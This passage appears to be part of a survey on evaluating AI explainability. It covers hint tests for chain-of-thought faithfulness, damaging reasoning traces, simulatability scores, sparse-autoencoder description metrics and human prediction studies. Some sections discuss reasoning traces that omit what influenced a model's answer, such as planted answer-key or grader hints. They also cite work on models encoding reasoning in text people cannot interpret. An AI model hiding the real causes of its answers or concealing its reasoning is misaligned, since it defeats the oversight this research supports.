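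The other difficulty grows as models improve. A model that ignores bad hints rarely switches its answer, so evaluators have few switched answers to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company stated that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

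### Deciding what counts as a mention

In practice, a program classifies thousands of traces by whether they acknowledge the hint, and the choice of program can change the result more than the choice of model does.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for 38 fixed patterns, such as "the professor suggested", put the rate at 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also read the traces that the search had missed, it rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, reading every trace on its own, gave the 69.7% already mentioned. The gap between the last two methods depends heavily on the type of hint:

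| Hint | Pattern search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission, and it lists C | 88.4% | 79.4% |

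The professor's row shows the problem. A trace might begin by noting that a professor favours C and then argue for C on chemical grounds alone. The pattern search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, and often found that it didn't. In 883 cases only the pattern search counted the trace as faithful, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

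The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor traces. That sounds better than it is, because two judges who said yes at random 97.3% and 53.9% of the time would agree on about 53.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pattern search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

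Neither column of the table can be treated as correct, because Young compared the methods with each other and not with labels that people had assigned by hand. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did compare a language-model judge with their own hand labels, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and the two agreed 80% of the time. But most of their traces didn't mention the hint, so a judge could score well by marking every trace as having no mention. Only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their conclusions held when they repeated their main analyses on traces that contained no hint words.

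### Damaging the reasoning trace

An evaluator can use hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace leaves out one particular cause of its answer. An evaluator with no particular cause in mind can instead test whether the answer depends on the trace at all, by damaging the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues tested a model of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each reasoning trace off after every sentence in turn, asked the model to answer immediately, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The score is the area above the resulting curve. Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no trace, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as four sentences are added back one at a time. The area above the curve is 0.30. A score of zero would mean the trace never changed the answer.

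The score was 0.44 on algebra problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the answer is settled before the model writes the reasoning, and by this score the science traces were almost entirely post-hoc. The model answered 96% of the science questions correctly without a trace, so a trace could do little to improve its accuracy.

They also inserted mistakes. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share who own at least four is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the trace and let the model continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although it had originally answered correctly. This test gave a score of 0.52 on the algebra problems and ranked the eight sets of questions in nearly the same order as before.

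Two further changes tested the other ways a trace could mislead. When the researchers replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than with no trace, so extra computation alone does not explain why traces help. When they reworded the trace, accuracy stayed about the same, so the information was probably not hidden in the phrasing. Both results are for one model from 2023. Young cites later work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that people cannot interpret, so an evaluator should repeat the rewording test on any model she evaluates.

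A low score is hard to interpret because it measures how much the model relies on the trace. Someone who knows that seven times eight is 56 can still explain correctly how multiplication works, and damaging the explanation wouldn't change her answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Reliance also tends to be highest where the model is weak. Larger models scored lower on most of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, perhaps partly because they need the trace less. On knowledge questions, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that three of the four models it covers depended more on their traces in languages with less training data.

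Tutek and co-authors change the model instead of the text. They train it to forget the knowledge in one step of the trace, then ask the question again without any trace. If the answer changes, the model was using that knowledge. A trace passes if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer, so longer traces have more chances to pass. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore also compute the share of steps that change the answer when forgotten.

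### Traces that carry a hint without naming it

A trace that the hint test classes as unfaithful can still affect the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava planted hints for three small models and found that at least 80% of the switched answers had traces that didn't mention the hint. When they replaced each of those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed for one model and one kind of hint.

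They measured this more directly by mixing prompts and traces. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the traces that the model wrote for each. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, researchers give the model the question without the hint, together with the trace it wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the increase must come from the trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the traces never named the professor.

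Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They are right that such a trace is more than a justification added after the decision. But suppose the professor's opinion led the model to write a one-sided chemical argument for C. The argument helped produce the answer, but it doesn't tell the reader why the model argued for C, which is what anyone looking for improper influences needs to know.

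Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and computed the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16, and they take this as a sign that the model had only lacked the space to mention it. However, if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would also be about 0.89. With other kinds of hint, the chance barely rose with k in the small models. They see this as evidence against luck as the explanation, but a very low chance per trace would produce the same result. A user also normally sees only one trace.

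### Predicting the model from its explanation

An evaluator can also use counterfactual simulation to test written explanations. If the loan model writes that it rejected an applicant for her short employment history, a reader should expect it to treat a similar applicant with a long history more favorably. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a score that doesn't require giving the model hints or damaging its trace.

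The model under test answers a question and explains its answer. The evaluator picks a related question. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. Finally the first model answers the related question, and the evaluator checks both predictions. Over many questions, this gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

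NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. The same six-point gain from a starting accuracy of 50% would give an NSG of only 0.12. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse. The score is unstable when the predictor is already very accurate, because the gain is divided by a small number. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a change of one percentage point moves the NSG by 0.20.

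The results of these tests depend mostly on the choice of related questions. Earlier tests often inserted a random word or changed one detail at a time. Such changes can produce patients who make no medical sense, and they can miss how details combine. If the questions are too far apart, the explanation may not help predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. The related question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, and the explanation doesn't show what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

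To solve this problem, the researchers used real records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Two records counted as related if they differed in at most two features, as when two patients matched except for age and cholesterol. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They averaged over five predictors to avoid depending on one.

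Explanations helped for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. The gains varied more between datasets, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no reliable benefit. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency capped the achievable NSG at 77.8%, but its actual score was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has another cause.

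Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

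One might suspect that any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, and the advantage was small but reliable:

| Family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, explanations by other models |
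|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues stress the difference between the columns, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The size of the second column matters as much, because explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained provide around nine-tenths of the gain. That part may still be accurate, since models with similar training may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But an NSG of 35% doesn't mean that the model used introspection to report 35% of its reasoning.

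The tasks are also much simpler than most of what people ask language models to do. Each has two possible answers and a short list of features, and Mayne and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to extend the score to free text. They did not use the strongest available models as predictors. A stronger predictor might learn more from the explanations, or might need them less because it already predicts well without them. A language model also can't stand in for the loan officer, since people may interpret the same explanation differently than a model does.

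### How both results can be right

The hint tests suggest that models' explanations often leave out what influenced the models, and the NSG results suggest that the explanations are informative. Both can be true, because an explanation can describe most of a model's behaviour correctly and still omit one cause.

The loan model from earlier explains its decisions by income and debt, which do drive most of them. Its explanations raise a predictor's score on 100 related applications from 80 correct to 86, so the NSG is 0.30. But the model also rejects anyone whose file contains a negative note from the branch manager, and it never mentions these notes in its explanations. If none of the 100 files contains a note, the NSG stays at 0.30. Even if a few notes turned two of the 86 correct predictions into errors, the NSG would fall only to 0.20, which still looks respectable. A hint test that added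 notes to the files would reveal the omission, but it wouldn't test whether income and debt affect decisions in the way the model describes.

NSG is therefore an average over whatever happens to vary among the related questions. Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters, and that the models they tested had no obvious incentive to conceal anything. NSG is useful for anticipating ordinary decisions, but an auditor looking for one forbidden factor should plant that factor in the questions.

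### When the metrics disagree

Different tests give conflicting results about which traces are faithful, which makes evaluation harder. Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. One Llama model did relatively well when they made it forget individual steps, while a Gemma model did badly on that test and better when they replaced the trace with dots.

The tests will sometimes disagree because of their design. If a trace matters, the answer should change when someone inserts a mistake into the trace and stay the same when someone rewords it. A model that ignores its trace completely will fail the first test and get a perfect score on the second.

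Sun and colleagues tested how far the metrics measure the same thing by training models on them. They sampled several traces per question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring traces. If two metrics measured the same property, training on one should raise the other. Among four tests that damage the trace, this happened in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, where chance alone would give about 36. Training on the forgetting test improved the other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The experiments used three fairly small models, but they suggest that when developers report progress on a single metric, that progress may not carry over to others.

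Correlations give a similar impression. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a new metric and compares it with existing ones on a single model and dataset. The new metric correlates at about 0.10 with tests that alter the text and at 0.25 with the forgetting test. The paper takes these low correlations as evidence that the metric captures something new, but they would be just as likely if the metric were mostly noise, and the two possibilities can't be distinguished without known correct answers. *The Reliance Hypothesis* compares three measures of the change in the answer for each kind of damage and finds correlations of at least 0.67 between them, so the choice of measure seems to matter less than the kind of damage.

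In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried to check faithfulness metrics against an outside standard, how often a model acknowledges hints. One model did so 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%, according to a panel of language models. One of the metrics compares a model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace. A larger shift should mean that the trace matters more, but the model that acknowledged fewer hints had the larger shift. Gradient-based metrics put the two models in the expected order. However, with only two models, a useless metric has an even chance of ordering them correctly, and the standard is itself a hint test that uses language models as judges.

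Young recommends reporting a range of rates from several classifiers, along with the full instructions given to any language model that acts as judge. An evaluator should also label a few hundred traces by hand, make sure enough of them mention the hint, and publish how many of those mentions the judge missed.

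## Scoring how interpretable the model itself is

A lender choosing between two models may want to know which one its staff could understand better, before anyone has explained any of the models' decisions. An evaluator can count the parts of models that are small enough to read or, for neural networks, measure how well a short description predicts what happens inside them. Either score costs much less than a study with loan officers, but both are proxies for how well people would understand the model.

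### Counting rules, inputs and levels

The usual counts are the number of inputs a model uses, rules, conditions in each rule, and levels in a decision tree. Developers can also keep these counts low by penalising extra rules during training, but they have to decide which count to keep low. A tree with five full levels contains 31 questions, while a tree that runs in a single chain might have ten questions and ten levels. The full tree is quicker to follow for one applicant, who answers at most five questions, but the chain is easier to take in as a whole because it has fewer questions.

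Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and finished.

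People slowed down most when the rules introduced new concepts, for example by defining "settled" as "calm or nodding" and then using "settled" in later rules. Adding such concepts increased response times by around 20 seconds. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds, although this effect was statistically reliable in only one of the two subject areas. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named and defined a concept separately than when the rules spelled it out each time. Naming a concept shortens the rules that use it, so an evaluator who counted conditions per rule would prefer the version that slowed people down.

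None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any added difficulty probably slowed them down instead. People in a hurry might make more mistakes.

A short model can still be misread. Suppose a lender uses two rules: reject anyone whose stability index is below 5, and approve anyone else who earns over $30,000. A loan officer might assume that the index measures time in a job when it actually counts changes of address. She might also conclude that the model ignores postcodes because neither rule mentions them, although the index could be calculated from postcodes. Counting the rules would not reveal either mistake. Even people who read the rules correctly can struggle to work out how a changed fact would affect the decision, and Lage and colleagues' participants were least accurate on questions of this kind.

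Size matters to some extent. Lage and colleagues cite experiments with house-price models in which people found longer explanations harder to use for prediction, but they also cite work in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Counts are most useful for comparing two versions of the same kind of model with the same inputs.

### Describing what a unit responds to

Counting parts is not very informative for a neural network with billions of weights, so researchers instead try to describe its units. A unit is any part that produces a single number for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is also a unit, and ideally responds to one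 recognisable thing.

These dictionaries are too large for people to describe by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, summarise an automated procedure that Bills and co-authors introduced in 2023:

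1. Run a large collection of text through the network and record how strongly the unit responds to each word.
2. Show a language model the passages with the strongest responses and ask it for a short description of what they share.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the unit responds.
4. Compare the predictions with the unit's actual responses.

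In the original version, called simulation, the predictor estimates how strongly the unit responds to each word, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real responses. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often ask the predictor yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, it says whether a passage activates the unit at all. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether they fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a unit for the American football position "tight end". The predictor should say yes when those two words are marked and no when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about coaches.

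A common score for yes-or-no answers is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages flagged + share of other passages not flagged)

Suppose a language model describes a unit as responding to complaints about late deliveries. Using this description, the predictor flags 45 of 50 passages that activate the unit and wrongly flags 10 of 50 that don't. The balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85, which seems good.

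But half the passages in the test activated the unit. If only one ordinary text in 1,000 does, then 100,000 texts include 100 that activate it, and the predictor flags 90 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 99,900, or 19,980 texts. Only 90 of the 20,070 flagged texts, about one in 223, activate the unit. The description is probably far too broad, perhaps covering complaints of every kind.

### Choosing a score that penalises broad descriptions

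*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this weakness. The test doubled the correct list of inputs for a unit by adding random ones, then checked whether the score fell noticeably. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of the real units tested. For a unit that responds to one text in 1,000, doubling the list wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other texts, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995, even though half the flags are now wrong.

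They also ran the opposite test, deleting half of the correct list to imitate a description that is too narrow. Five scores passed both tests, including correlation and F1. For this purpose, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (activating texts + flagged texts)

The late-delivery description has an F1 of 0.86 on the balanced test but less than 0.01 on the 100,000 ordinary texts. F1 is useful only if the sample reflects how rarely the unit responds. The same is true of correlation. It failed when Oikarinen and colleagues followed Bills and co-authors in taking half the inputs from those that activated the unit most strongly.

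A realistic sample takes more work, because an evaluator would need about 50,000 random texts to find 50 that activate the unit. She can save effort by testing activating and non-activating texts separately and then weighting the results by how often the unit activates, as in the example above. But she still needs many non-activating texts. If the predictor flagged none of 50 such texts, it could still wrongly flag up to 6% of non-activating texts overall, in which case only about one flag in 68 would be right.

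### Answers that the test passages give away

The passages can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 units on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of units and their scores. The site's software had trimmed most of the activating passages so that the word with the strongest response was in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle word is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

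Neuronpedia had not saved which words it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. Under a different assumption about the marks, the rule scored 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marked words and does not depend on that assumption, scored 0.969. The language models may not have used these clues. They rarely followed the middle-word clue when it conflicted with the right answer, though there were only 16 such cases for each model.

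An evaluator can check for the problem by shuffling the descriptions, so that the predictor reads one written for a different unit. Chen did this with passages cut at random points. A commercial prediction model had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so nearly all of its score depended on having the right description. Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, but the control takes little enough work that anyone who publishes such scores could run it.

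### Asking people to choose between two images

People can do the predicting themselves. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units in an image classifier. Each participant saw reference images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to put the unit's pattern into words, so the test also works for textures and shapes that are hard to describe.

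The researchers compared synthetic images, which a computer adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible, with photographs, which were included only as a simple baseline. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, experts in neural networks did no better than other people. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but participants did better with photographs in both.

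These percentages are close to the best that people could achieve, because the researchers chose the new photographs from those that activated the unit most and least. Most real inputs fall in between. Two-choice tests also work poorly for units that rarely activate, because they can miss that a description is too broad. Someone who believes that a unit responds to all animals, when it responds only to dogs, will still choose correctly between a dog and a car. The share of correct choices estimates AUC, the chance that an activating image looks like a better match than a non-activating one, and AUC was among the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for overly broad descriptions.

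### Scoring networks that have learned nothing

Randomising a network's weights is a useful check on heatmaps, and Heap and colleagues used the same idea to check description scores. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies, had a language model describe 100 units from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

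In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. On the largest model, the results overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider for small models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study found a clear difference for one-layer models. When they replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect units with no pattern.

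The descriptions of the random networks can be accurate. A network with random weights still receives different numbers for different words, so some of its units will respond mainly to one word. "The word *river*" can correctly describe such a unit even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's responses were spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random networks. Units that respond to a single word and units that represent an abstract idea can both get high description scores, so an evaluator should report the spread as well.

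Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder, fixing parts of it at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. The restricted autoencoders had a description score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This is only limited evidence against autoencoders, because the researchers still trained the rest of each restricted one. In one version, the dictionary entries could also turn up to 37 degrees away from their random starting directions, which leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, a developer can't use a score of 0.87 to show that the dictionary entries had to be learned.

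The researchers also created artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four autoencoder designs on it. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reproducing a layer's activity accurately is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

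### Benchmarks for autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight measures into a benchmark and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. One measure is a description score. Another tests whether a single unit can separate texts that contain a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts that don't. A third tests whether changing units can switch the language model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

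The measures often give conflicting results. As dictionaries grew, their description scores generally improved, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to 95% of words starting with S but not to the rest, because other units respond to those instead. "Words that start with S" would score well as a description of this unit, but someone who used the unit to find such words would miss 5% of them for no obvious reason. The researchers advise against combining the measures into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

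Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures and recommended dropping two, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. At some settings, both got worse as training continued, so a developer who relied on them would prefer an untrained autoencoder. The description score was more stable. It averaged 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder, and a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs was unlikely to be noise. Chanin could not check whether this score measures the right thing, because his artificial data had known features but no text to describe.

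In contrast, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found description scores unreliable. The researchers varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and their wording. On a small Pythia model, the choice of sample explained 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the autoencoder's design explained less than 7%. With most measures, the ten highest-scoring units from one sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when the researchers reworded a description without changing its meaning.

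The two results are compatible because Chanin examined an average over many units, while van der Ben and colleagues followed individual units. Errors on single units largely cancel out in an average. A developer who keeps the procedure fixed can therefore reproduce an average score fairly closely, but she shouldn't compare it with another team's score on different text. An auditor who wants to rely on a single unit should score it on several samples.

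*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares units with concepts people labelled in photographs. Only the paper's own measures clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. This result is promising, but other researchers need to confirm it.

### Whether the unit matters to the output

Chen cites work by Huang and co-authors showing that a description of a unit can score highly and still miss what the unit does inside the model. Suppose an auditor describes a unit in a loan model as responding to mentions of pregnancy, and the description scores well even on a realistic sample. She knows what activates the unit, but not whether the model uses it to make decisions.

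To find out, she has to change the unit. She could set it to zero on 300 applications that mention pregnancy and count how many decisions change, then do the same with other units that are about as active. If zeroing this unit changes 60 decisions and zeroing each of the others changes around five, the model probably depends on it. Even if very few change, she can't conclude that the model ignores pregnancy, because other units may carry the same information. She would also need to edit the applications themselves and compare the decisions.

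Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. On the test that includes the Paris example, Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This uncertainty about the concepts matters to someone who wants to know how the model works, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output.

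A good score also doesn't show that the descriptions help anyone. An auditor with 73,728 accurate descriptions would still have to choose which ones to read, and she might do better with another tool. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their benchmark's tasks. A direct test would be to plant a fault in a model, give one group of auditors the descriptions and another group a simpler tool, and count how many in each group find the fault.

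## Testing whether people understand the model

A loan officer who has studied a model's past decisions and their explanations should be able to predict its next decision. In a simulation test, the evaluator hides that decision and asks her to predict it, even if she would decide differently.

### How a prediction test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Their forward simulation test has four phases:

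1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They put the examples away and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2. An officer who predicts 20 of 32 outputs correctly before seeing explanations and 24 afterwards has gained 12.5 percentage points. Without the phase 2 baseline, an evaluator would know only that she got 75% right, and might attribute all of that accuracy to the explanations.

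People can also score well by knowing the subject instead of the model. If a classifier is right about 90% of film reviews, someone who judges the reviews without considering the classifier could predict up to 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which means this strategy could predict only 50% of the outputs. They also made participants predict every output. If participants could skip inputs, a method whose explanations cover only a few kinds of input could still score well.

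In a counterfactual simulation test, participants predict the model's outputs for edited inputs, once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits change the model's output.

The weak point of both tests is the fixed order. By the last phase of the forward test, participants have seen explanations, but they have also studied the examples twice and practised predicting. Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) criticise the design for this reason and assign different people to see explanations or not. They give another group heatmaps that mark visually striking parts of each image but contain no information about the classifier. If these heatmaps also improve predictions, some of the benefit comes from having any heatmap, perhaps because people look at the image more carefully.

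### When the explanation gives the answer away

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, participants see an explanation of the same output they have to predict. With many explanation methods, this makes the test trivial. An explanation from LIME, for example, usually includes the probability the model gave to its answer. An officer who sees "approve: 0.92" next to an application can get a perfect score without learning anything about the model. This problem, called leakage, may remain even if the number is deleted. If the explanation colours reasons for approval green and reasons for refusal red, she can just see which colour dominates.

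Hase and Bansal avoid leakage in the forward test by never showing explanations for the inputs that people have to predict. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays on the screen, but it explains the model's output on the original input, and participants already know that output.

Each design has a drawback. The forward test depends on memory, and some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. A method could therefore fail this test and still help an officer who has the explanation in front of her. The counterfactual test requires edited inputs, which can be strange. For example, one edited review praises a film as "vibrant with devoid events".

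### How much explanations improve predictions

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for film reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy by 10 points in the counterfactual tests. No other gain was statistically reliable, even when the researchers combined explanations from four methods.

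The study could easily have missed a useful gain, because its margins of error were between 7 and 14 points. The two results that passed the usual statistical threshold are also uncertain, because the study made 20 comparisons and about one would pass by chance even if no method worked.

An explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the model's output. In one example, the classifier judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the method Anchor gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the explanation. Participants then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Under Anchor's rule, reviews with "bittersweet" are very likely to get a positive output. The rule doesn't apply to reviews without that word, so participants couldn't use it to work out that the new output was negative.

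Colin and colleagues used images, and recruited 1,150 people online. Their score, which they call utility, is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. Participants trained and predicted in three sessions, and these are the combined scores for three of the heatmaps:

| Task | Uninformative heatmap | SmoothGrad | GradCAM |
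|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Two kinds of leaf | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Photographs, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal. People who trained without explanations correctly predicted its outputs 62% of the time on average, compared with 82% for those who trained with GradCAM heatmaps. Heatmaps suit this case because people only have to notice that the background is highlighted. On the misclassified photographs, none of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested did better than no explanation. A heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not which feature it used, so a highlighted dog's ear could indicate shape, colour or texture.

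### Whether more faithful explanations teach people more

Colin and colleagues report that none of the computed faithfulness scores they tested predicted when a heatmap would help people. If the scores measured something useful to people, the methods with the best scores should have led to the best predictions. They found SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, which used different images, it had done worse than a single heatmap.

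Other studies of images found similar results. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) found that computed scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. On dog breeds, people who had heatmaps and the AI's help did worse than the AI alone. The study measured joint decisions, not understanding, and a comparison with the AI alone can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of involving a person. Baer and colleagues cite two further studies. HIVE, a 2022 evaluation of visual explanations by Kim and co-authors, found that explanations raised people's trust even when they were incorrect. In 2026, Kares and co-authors compared three heatmap methods using people's ratings, people's performance and computed scores, and found that which method came out best depended on the measure.

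Faithfulness may still matter to users despite these results. Heatmaps also differ in how easy they are to read, so people may learn more from a smooth patch than from a scatter of dots, even if the dots are more faithful. The methods in these studies often had similar faithfulness scores, which left little difference for people to benefit from. People can also recognise a dog without any heatmap, which hides the effect of a bad one.

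To isolate faithfulness, an evaluator has to vary it while keeping everything else about the explanation the same. Baer and colleagues did this with an artificial task in which 200 participants saw curves that fluctuated randomly. The researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in each curve, covering 15% of its length. The random fluctuations were about as large as the added peak or valley, so people could hardly find it by eye.

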